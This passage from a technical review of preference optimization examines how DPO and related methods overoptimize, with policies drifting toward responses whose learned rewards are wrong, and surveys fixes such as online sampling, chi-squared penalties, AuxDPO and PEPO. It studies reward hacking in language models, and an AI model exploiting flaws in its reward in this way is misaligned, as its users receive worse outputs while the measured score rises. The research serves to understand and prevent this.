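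The use of GPT-4 as the judge is another weakness. In the 2023 paper, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% of the time when comparing DPO and PPO summaries, about as often as people agreed with one another (65%). With a simpler prompt, however, it chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The policies were also trained on human choices but evaluated by GPT-4. If GPT-4's judgments differ from the labelers', a policy could fit the labelers' choices better and still score worse.

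It is also debatable whether *overoptimization* is the right word. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a fixed proxy score rose while the gold score fell. DPO has no separate proxy score to watch. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proposes using the implicit reward as the proxy, because every policy is the KL-regularized optimum for its own implicit reward. Averaged over the policy's own responses, that reward is

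$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x, y)\big] = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

so in a run where the KL divergence rises and the win rate falls, a proxy is in fact rising as quality falls. But the equation holds for any policy, including one that drifts at random, and the implicit reward changes with every training step. It cannot show that the policy has found and exploited particular errors, in the way that the "stubbornly postponees" summaries did.

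*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues instead that DPO's problem is overfitting to its training data, which it distinguishes from reward overoptimization because DPO never uses a reward model to score newly generated responses. The mechanisms do differ, though overoptimization in the broad sense covers both. But two of the 2024 findings don't look like ordinary overfitting. The win rate began to fall before the policy had seen most of the pairs even once, and the loss on held-out data, which should get worse when a model overfits, barely tracked the win rate.

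### Tests with other judges and larger models

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used one "golden" reward model both to label pairs of Reddit summaries and to judge the trained policies. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with three random seeds. At $\beta = 0.01$, DPO's win rate peaked after 30–40% of the data and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Neither a length correction nor an extra supervised loss on the preferred responses prevented this. Because the same reward model produced the labels and the judgments, a mismatch between them cannot explain the decline.

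Whether a correction appears to work can depend on the judge. In a dialogue test from the same paper, length-corrected DPO beat plain DPO by 2 points according to a trained reward model (83.9% against 81.8%), but lost by 13 points according to GPT-4 (58.0% against 71.1%).

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained larger models, the 7B and 35B versions of Cohere's Command R, with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC's. They used a reward model to estimate how likely each policy's responses were to beat those of GPT-3.5-Turbo, then plotted this win probability against the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses rather than against KL divergence. Win probability was again highest at intermediate likelihoods. A quadratic curve fit the data with about 25% less error than a straight line at both model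 sizes. Response length had no significant correlation with likelihood, which is further evidence that length alone does not explain the peak.

Policies that kept a high likelihood did answer factual questions better. Those with a somewhat lower likelihood gave more varied responses and did better on open-ended prompts, until the variety came from irrelevant or nonsensical words. Shi and colleagues propose a warning sign for this point. For DPO and IPO, the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens rose at first and then fell, often starting to fall at about the same time as the win probability. With the hinge loss, the entropy kept rising, but the total probability of those ten tokens fell. These signals are easy to monitor and would be valuable because the loss predicts quality poorly, but entropy and win probability don't always turn down together, so the signals aren't a reliable stopping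 rule.

*RePO* (2025) reports a similar rise and fall for a method without a reference model. Because KL divergence can't be measured without a reference, the paper tracks how far training has gone by the average gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses. The pattern therefore appears with several measures of training progress. The Pythia experiments showed improvement from 1B to 6.9B, but none of these tests used a model larger than 35B, so it is unknown how severe the problem is in much larger models.

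### Online and offline training at the same KL divergence

DPO normally trains *offline*, on a fixed set of responses, whereas RLHF trains *online*, on responses that the policy generates as it learns. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) isolates this difference by using the IPO loss for both. A golden preference model with 11 billion parameters relabeled the response pairs in four public datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot comparisons. The offline policies trained directly on these pairs. The online policies trained on their own new responses, labeled by a proxy preference model that had been trained on the same pairs. Both approaches therefore had the same information about the golden model's preferences.

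Online and offline training both overoptimized. On all four datasets, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. But online training generally achieved a higher win rate at the same divergence, and its peak was higher on every dataset. The gap was largest for summarization and helpfulness. If anything, the comparison favored offline training, because Tang and colleagues pooled the offline results over a range of learning rates, regularization strengths and training lengths but hardly tuned the online runs.

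Tang and colleagues changed only the source of the responses, so their result is better evidence on online versus offline training than DPO's lead over PPO in the sentiment test. That test compared two different algorithms, and PPO can use a lot of KL divergence for a given improvement, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. The result from Tang and colleagues also means that removing the separate preference model did not remove overoptimization, and in these experiments the policies did better with one.

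They then tested several explanations for the gap:

- **Coverage.** Online training sees a wider range of responses. The researchers saved every response and label from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. Except on the chatbot data, this was little better than the original offline training. Without shuffling, the same data reproduce the online run exactly, so the order matters as well as the content.
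- **Quality.** Offline data might simply contain worse responses. But pairs generated by the final, high-scoring online policy produced an offline policy only slightly better than the supervised model. Data worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the supervised model, where training starts.
- **Accuracy as a classifier.** Offline policies picked the preferred response in the original pairs 60–70% of the time and online policies no more than about half the time, yet the online policies wrote better responses.
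- **Model size.** Increasing the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly.

The likelihood of the preferred responses fell in all these experiments, and it fell most in the offline ones. The gap between online and offline training also mostly persisted when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised training on the better response of each pair. With this supervised loss, however, training on shuffled online data closed most of the gap, so coverage may matter more for some losses than for others.

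Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found a large gap between offline and online DPO when training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, offline DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 27.3% to 53.2%, and online DPO raised it to 83.1%. A version that updated the response-generating model only every ten steps reached 81.6%. In mathematics, where a program checked the answers, offline DPO improved accuracy on the Math500 benchmark from 47.4% to 53.7%, while updating the response-generating model every 100 steps gave 58.9%. Most of the benefit of online training seems to be available without updating that model at every step. Lanchantin and colleagues did not match the runs on KL divergence. For AlpacaEval, they selected each method's best checkpoint on held-out prompts, so that comparison covers peak performance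 but not the decline after it.

*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared online and offline DPO on a model that predicts protein structures, using a limited number of scored samples. With 100 samples, the two methods were about equal. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average structural similarity score of 0.71, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 with every number of samples tested. Offline DPO's score therefore plateaued rather than fell. The experiment used only one protein, but online DPO's advantage was clear across five random seeds.

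*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) tested models that turn requests about sound into settings in a fixed format, using requests unlike those in training. At low $\beta$, models trained with offline DPO often failed to produce the format. An online reinforcement learning method was more stable because any badly formatted response it generated immediately received a negative reward. The paper attributes DPO's failure to training only on the two responses in each pair, which lets the probabilities of all other responses change without supervision.

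## Why the KL term in DPO does not prevent overoptimization, and proposed corrections

The derivation of DPO guarantees that the policy is the KL-regularized optimum for some reward function, but not that this reward function is right. DPO infers the reward from a limited set of comparisons, and any error in it carries over to the policy. The KL term could limit the damage, but it is weaker in real training because the comparisons include very few of the possible responses, KL divergence rises slowly as the policy moves toward responses with unreliable rewards, and a network with a fixed number of weights cannot represent every reward function.

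### Responses missing from the data

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives each a third of its probability. The data contain two comparisons between A and B, and each of them wins once. One policy is identical to the reference, and another gives A and B 1% each and C 98%. In this example, adapted from Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, both policies have a margin of zero between A and B, so both have a DPO loss of 0.69 per comparison, the lowest possible with these contradictory labels. But the second policy produces C, which nobody has evaluated, 98% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.99 nats, compared with zero for the first policy, so a KL penalty measured on each policy's own responses would distinguish them, but the DPO loss doesn't include one.

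The second policy is consistent with the derivation because, at $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF would produce it from a reward function that assigns C a reward 0.46 higher than A and B. The comparisons neither support nor contradict that reward function.

The contradictory labels give the loss a finite minimum, but they don't determine how much probability goes to unseen responses. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all the responses seen for a prompt by the same factor, say 0.5, and give the freed probability to unseen responses. For any set of comparisons, every margin stays the same, so the loss does too. A typical prompt in a preference dataset has two seen responses and an astronomical number of unseen ones.

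In practice, training starts at the reference policy and changes shared weights, so it doesn't pick at random among policies with equal loss. To see which policy it reaches, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to choose sequences of actions, using a single preference between two sequences as data. They first trained the network on the preferred sequence with supervised learning, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data, while the probability of the sequences in the pair fell.

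*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that this gap remains even when the policy fits the data accurately. In the paper's construction, the reference policy never produces C, and the trained policy's implicit rewards for A and B are both slightly too low. If they are too low by 0.01 and $\beta = 0.1$, A and B each lose 9.5% of the probability they should have, and C receives it. The KL divergence is then infinite, because the reference gives C a probability of zero. A real language model gives every response some probability, so its divergence stays finite, but it can still be large. If the reference gives C a probability of $e^{-200}$, as it might for a long and unusual text, producing C 9.5% of the time adds about 19 nats to the divergence.

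The general condition concerns *coverage*, or how well the responses in the data represent those a trained policy might produce. Song and colleagues show that DPO needs global coverage, which limits how many times more probable a response can be under any policy than under the reference. For language models, any such limit is too large to be useful. With $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, the reference must give at least one of them a probability of $10^{-470}$ or less. A policy could in principle always produce that response, making it at least $10^{470}$ times more probable than under the reference.

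RLHF measures KL divergence on the policy's own samples, so it needs only local coverage, meaning coverage of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. If the reward model's scores all lie between −1 and 1, the optimal policy's divergence cannot exceed $2/\beta$, or 20 nats at $\beta = 0.1$. Practitioners usually bound the scores by clipping or normalizing them. Without bounded scores, this guarantee no longer holds, and RLHF could fail in the same way as DPO.

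### What fresh samples change

Song and colleagues therefore propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds the KL measurement that DPO lacks. At each step, it computes the DPO loss on pairs from the dataset and samples new responses from the current policy to estimate and penalize the KL divergence. The new responses need no labels or reward model, but generating them takes time.

In a test on Reddit summaries with three random seeds, HyPO reduced the KL divergence of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from 69 nats to 49, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the baseline 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for DPO. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. These results support measuring the divergence directly, although the unlabeled samples used to do so can only keep the policy near the reference,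 not correct the policy's implicit reward. HyPO's summaries also had a lower win rate than PPO's did in earlier work with a similar setup.

Online DPO repeatedly samples responses from the current policy and labels them. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that each round improves the coverage of the next. As the policy approaches the optimum, it samples more of the responses that the optimum favors, so the new comparisons are more informative. The paper proves that, for a simple class of policies and large enough batches, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. In the worst case, a method limited to pairs from the initial policy must roughly quadruple its number of comparisons to halve its error.

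However, better coverage may not explain all of the benefit, because most of the benefit disappeared when Tang and colleagues trained offline on shuffled data from an online run.

### KL divergence is a weak penalty for uncertainty

Even a correctly measured KL divergence can be modest when the probability of one response has changed enormously. At a divergence of 5 nats, a policy can put half its probability on a response that it makes 44,000 times more probable than the reference does. If the data contain few or no examples of that response, its estimated reward may be badly wrong.

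Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use a measure that is more closely tied to this risk. Their coverage coefficient is the average ratio of policy to reference probability, taken over the policy's own responses:

$$\kappa_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If $e(x, y)$ is the error in the estimated reward, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

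$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[|e(x, y)|\big] \le \sqrt{\kappa_\pi}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e(x, y)^2\big]}$$

The second factor on the right is the typical error on the reference policy's responses, which training can make small. The coefficient limits how much that error can grow when the policy changes. For a policy that always produces one response, the coefficient is the inverse of that response's probability under the reference, which is also the average number of reference samples needed to see it once. If that probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the coefficient rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, while the KL divergence only doubles, from 6.9 nats to 13.8.

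The chi-squared divergence equals $(\kappa_\pi - 1)/2$, so penalizing it penalizes poor coverage directly. Huang and colleagues add it to the KL penalty and repeat the derivation of DPO. The result, chi-squared preference optimization ($\chi$PO), differs from DPO in essentially one line. Where the DPO loss has $\log z$, with $z = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the new loss has

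$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

The logarithm has to stay because the chi-squared penalty alone can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, which makes it impossible to recover the reward from the policy. The full method also clips the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards.

Let $R$ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. With a KL penalty alone, the optimal policy can make a response up to $\exp(R/\beta)$ times more probable than the reference does. With the combined penalty, the limit is about $1 + R/\beta$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

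### An example with the wrong reward

An example from Huang and colleagues shows the effect of this difference. A prompt has four responses, two of which are rare, with a probability of 5% each under the reference policy. One rare response is the best of the four and the other is worthless. The dataset has ten comparisons between responses drawn from the reference. About 12% of such datasets contain neither rare response, so the data can't show which is the good one. Suppose the learner is choosing between two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the two rare responses, and settles on the wrong one. At $\beta = 0.1$, the resulting policies are:

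| | Common | Rare, good | Rare, bad | Other | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Fitted reward | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| DPO | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| $\chi$PO | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

DPO's policy scores 0.67 higher than the reference on the fitted reward. Its KL divergence from the reference is 2.6 nats, which adds a penalty of only 0.26, so the KL term doesn't prevent the shift. The chi-squared term would add another 0.83, making the total penalty larger than the reward gain. DPO also makes the common response much less probable, although that response wins most of its comparisons. This is one way the probability of preferred responses can fall during training.

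A larger $\beta$ would largely fix this failure, since DPO earns about 0.33 at $\beta = 0.5$ despite the wrong reward. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt, on which the common response is only slightly better than the others. DPO needs a small $\beta$ to learn to favor that response, but a large one for the first prompt. They prove that when the good response can't be identified from the data, DPO with any single $\beta$ can earn less than always choosing the common response, by a gap that shrinks only as $1/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. For $\chi$PO, the gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

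$\chi$PO is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover other policies poorly. The guarantee assumes that the preference pairs come from the reference policy, that the network can represent the optimal policy, and that implicit rewards are bounded. The best $\beta$ also depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance.

### How much the chi-squared term helps in practice

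Huang and colleagues compared the two methods by training Pythia-1B to summarize Reddit posts, with three random seeds and GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates at the end of training were:

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | DPO | $\chi$PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
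| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At $\beta = 0.005$, DPO's summaries almost never win after four training passes, while $\chi$PO's win about half the time. But with the usual settings, $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass, the difference is well within the margin of error. The evidence therefore indicates that $\chi$PO is much less sensitive than DPO to a poor choice of $\beta$ or too much training, but not that it produces a better policy when both are well chosen. $\chi$PO also still overoptimizes, since its win rate at $\beta = 0.05$ falls by 8.5 points between one pass and four.

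Comparing the methods at the same $\beta$ favors $\chi$PO, because $\chi$PO stays much closer to the reference model at a given $\beta$. Comparing them at equal KL divergence would show how much of the benefit comes from the type of penalty and how much from its strength. The experiment also used only a 1-billion-parameter model, the size that overoptimized most in the earlier Pythia experiments.

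### Whether a supervised loss is enough

A simpler correction adds an ordinary supervised loss to DPO, which penalizes the policy for giving low probability to responses like those in the data. This does fix the problem in the example with A, B and C. The policy that moves 98% of its probability to C has a supervised loss of 4.6 on A and B, compared with 1.1 for the reference.

Researchers disagree about how far this protection extends. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) group the method with $\chi$PO as provably robust to poor coverage, citing a 2024 proof by Zhihan Liu and colleagues. Huang and colleagues had already objected that the proof requires a convex set of possible rewards, meaning that if the model can represent two reward functions, it can also represent any weighted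 average of them. Neural networks don't generally have this property.

In the four-response example, the true reward and the wrong one differ only in which rare response they favor, and the reference policy gives both responses the same probability. The supervised loss is therefore the same for the two resulting policies and does not help choose between them. If the model could also represent the average of the two rewards, the supervised loss would favor that average. The resulting policy would produce the common response 83% of the time and get a reward of about 0.50, more than $\chi$PO gets.

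The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since Barla and colleagues also note that only the $\chi$PO guarantee extends to non-convex classes. The counterexample shows only that a supervised loss can fail, not that it usually does. But in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, DPO with a supervised loss still overoptimized at a small $\beta$, so there are both practical and theoretical reasons not to rely on a supervised loss alone.

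### Rewards the network cannot represent

Better coverage and a stronger penalty both rely on the network being able to represent the right policy. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO can fail when it cannot, even with unlimited data and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

In their example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single adjustable parameter $\theta$. The probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so making the first response more probable always makes the second less probable. The reference policy has $\theta = 0$ and gives all three equal probability. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. Their rewards differ by 1, and the DPO loss on those comparisons is lowest when $\beta\theta = 1$. DPO therefore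 raises $\theta$, which makes the second-best response more probable than the best one. The comparisons that involve the best response are too few to prevent this.

At $\beta = 1$, the outcomes are:

| | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 1 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

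RLHF avoids the problem because its reward model is separate from the policy and can represent all three rewards. It then searches for the best policy the single parameter allows. DPO instead fits the policy's implicit reward to the comparisons, which gives more weight to pairs that appear more often. If all three pairs appeared equally often, DPO would move the policy in the right direction.

Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage isn't sufficient for DPO, since their reference policy has global coverage, giving every response a probability of one third. Song and colleagues had proved that global coverage is sufficient if the policy's implicit reward is accurate on the reference policy's responses. The two results are compatible because the one-parameter policy cannot meet that condition.

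The proposed correction, AuxDPO, gives each response in the dataset an extra trainable score, which it adds to the implicit reward. These scores account for the part of the reward that the network can't represent. A penalty restricts them to changes that would not affect RLHF's solution, at least when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to the reference. In the example, the first two responses must therefore have the same extra score, so only $\theta$ can produce the difference in their rewards. As long as every pair appears at least occasionally, AuxDPO converges to $\theta = -0.5$ when $\beta = 1$. The expected reward is then 2.20, which is higher than the reference policy's but lower than RLHF's because $\beta$ is not large.

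Gopalan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The original model answered 25.4% correctly. DPO raised this to 27.1%, IPO to 31.7%, and AuxDPO to 39.3%, though IPO beat AuxDPO in one comparison with a 1-billion-parameter model. The improvement over DPO is large, but the tests don't establish that misspecification caused DPO's weaker results. They also don't measure how quality changes with KL divergence, so it is unknown whether AuxDPO would eventually overoptimize. The example with a one-parameter policy doesn't establish how often the problem arises in practice, because a network with billions of weights is far more flexible.

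### Combining policies trained on separate data

The guarantee for $\chi$PO assumes that the response pairs come from the reference policy, which is often untrue. UltraFeedback, for instance, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. Barla and colleagues developed pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization (PEPO) for this situation. It estimates uncertainty from disagreement between the models in an ensemble and can be used without knowing how the data were generated.

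PEPO splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. To save memory, each policy is a small set of added weights on a shared base model. When generating, PEPO adjusts the policies to a common scale, takes the lowest probability that any of them gives each response, and rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose one policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and another gives them 0.60, 0.02 and 0.38. Ignoring the adjustment, the lower probability for each response is 0.60, 0.02 and 0.10. Dividing these by their sum, 0.72, gives final probabilities of 0.83, 0.03 and 0.14. The response that both policies favor becomes more likely, and the one that only the first policy favors becomes very unlikely.

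Computing that sum over all possible texts is infeasible, so PEPO uses rejection sampling. It samples a complete response from one policy, computes the response's probability under every policy, and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest of these values divided by the value under the policy that generated it. In the example, this takes 1.4 attempts on average. If the lowest probabilities summed to only 0.01, it would take 100. Generation is therefore slowest on prompts where the policies disagree most. Barla and colleagues also offer an approximation that rescales one token at a time and takes less computation, but it does not sample exactly from the combined policy.

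In the reported experiments, PEPO consistently improved on DPO with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and also worked well with Yi-34B. However, the proof of its robustness covers only finite tables of prompts and responses, in which a model learns each entry separately. Neural networks generalize between responses, and all the policies in PEPO's ensemble start from the same base model. If most labelers favor longer answers, every part of the data will contain that bias, and the policies may all make the same mistake.
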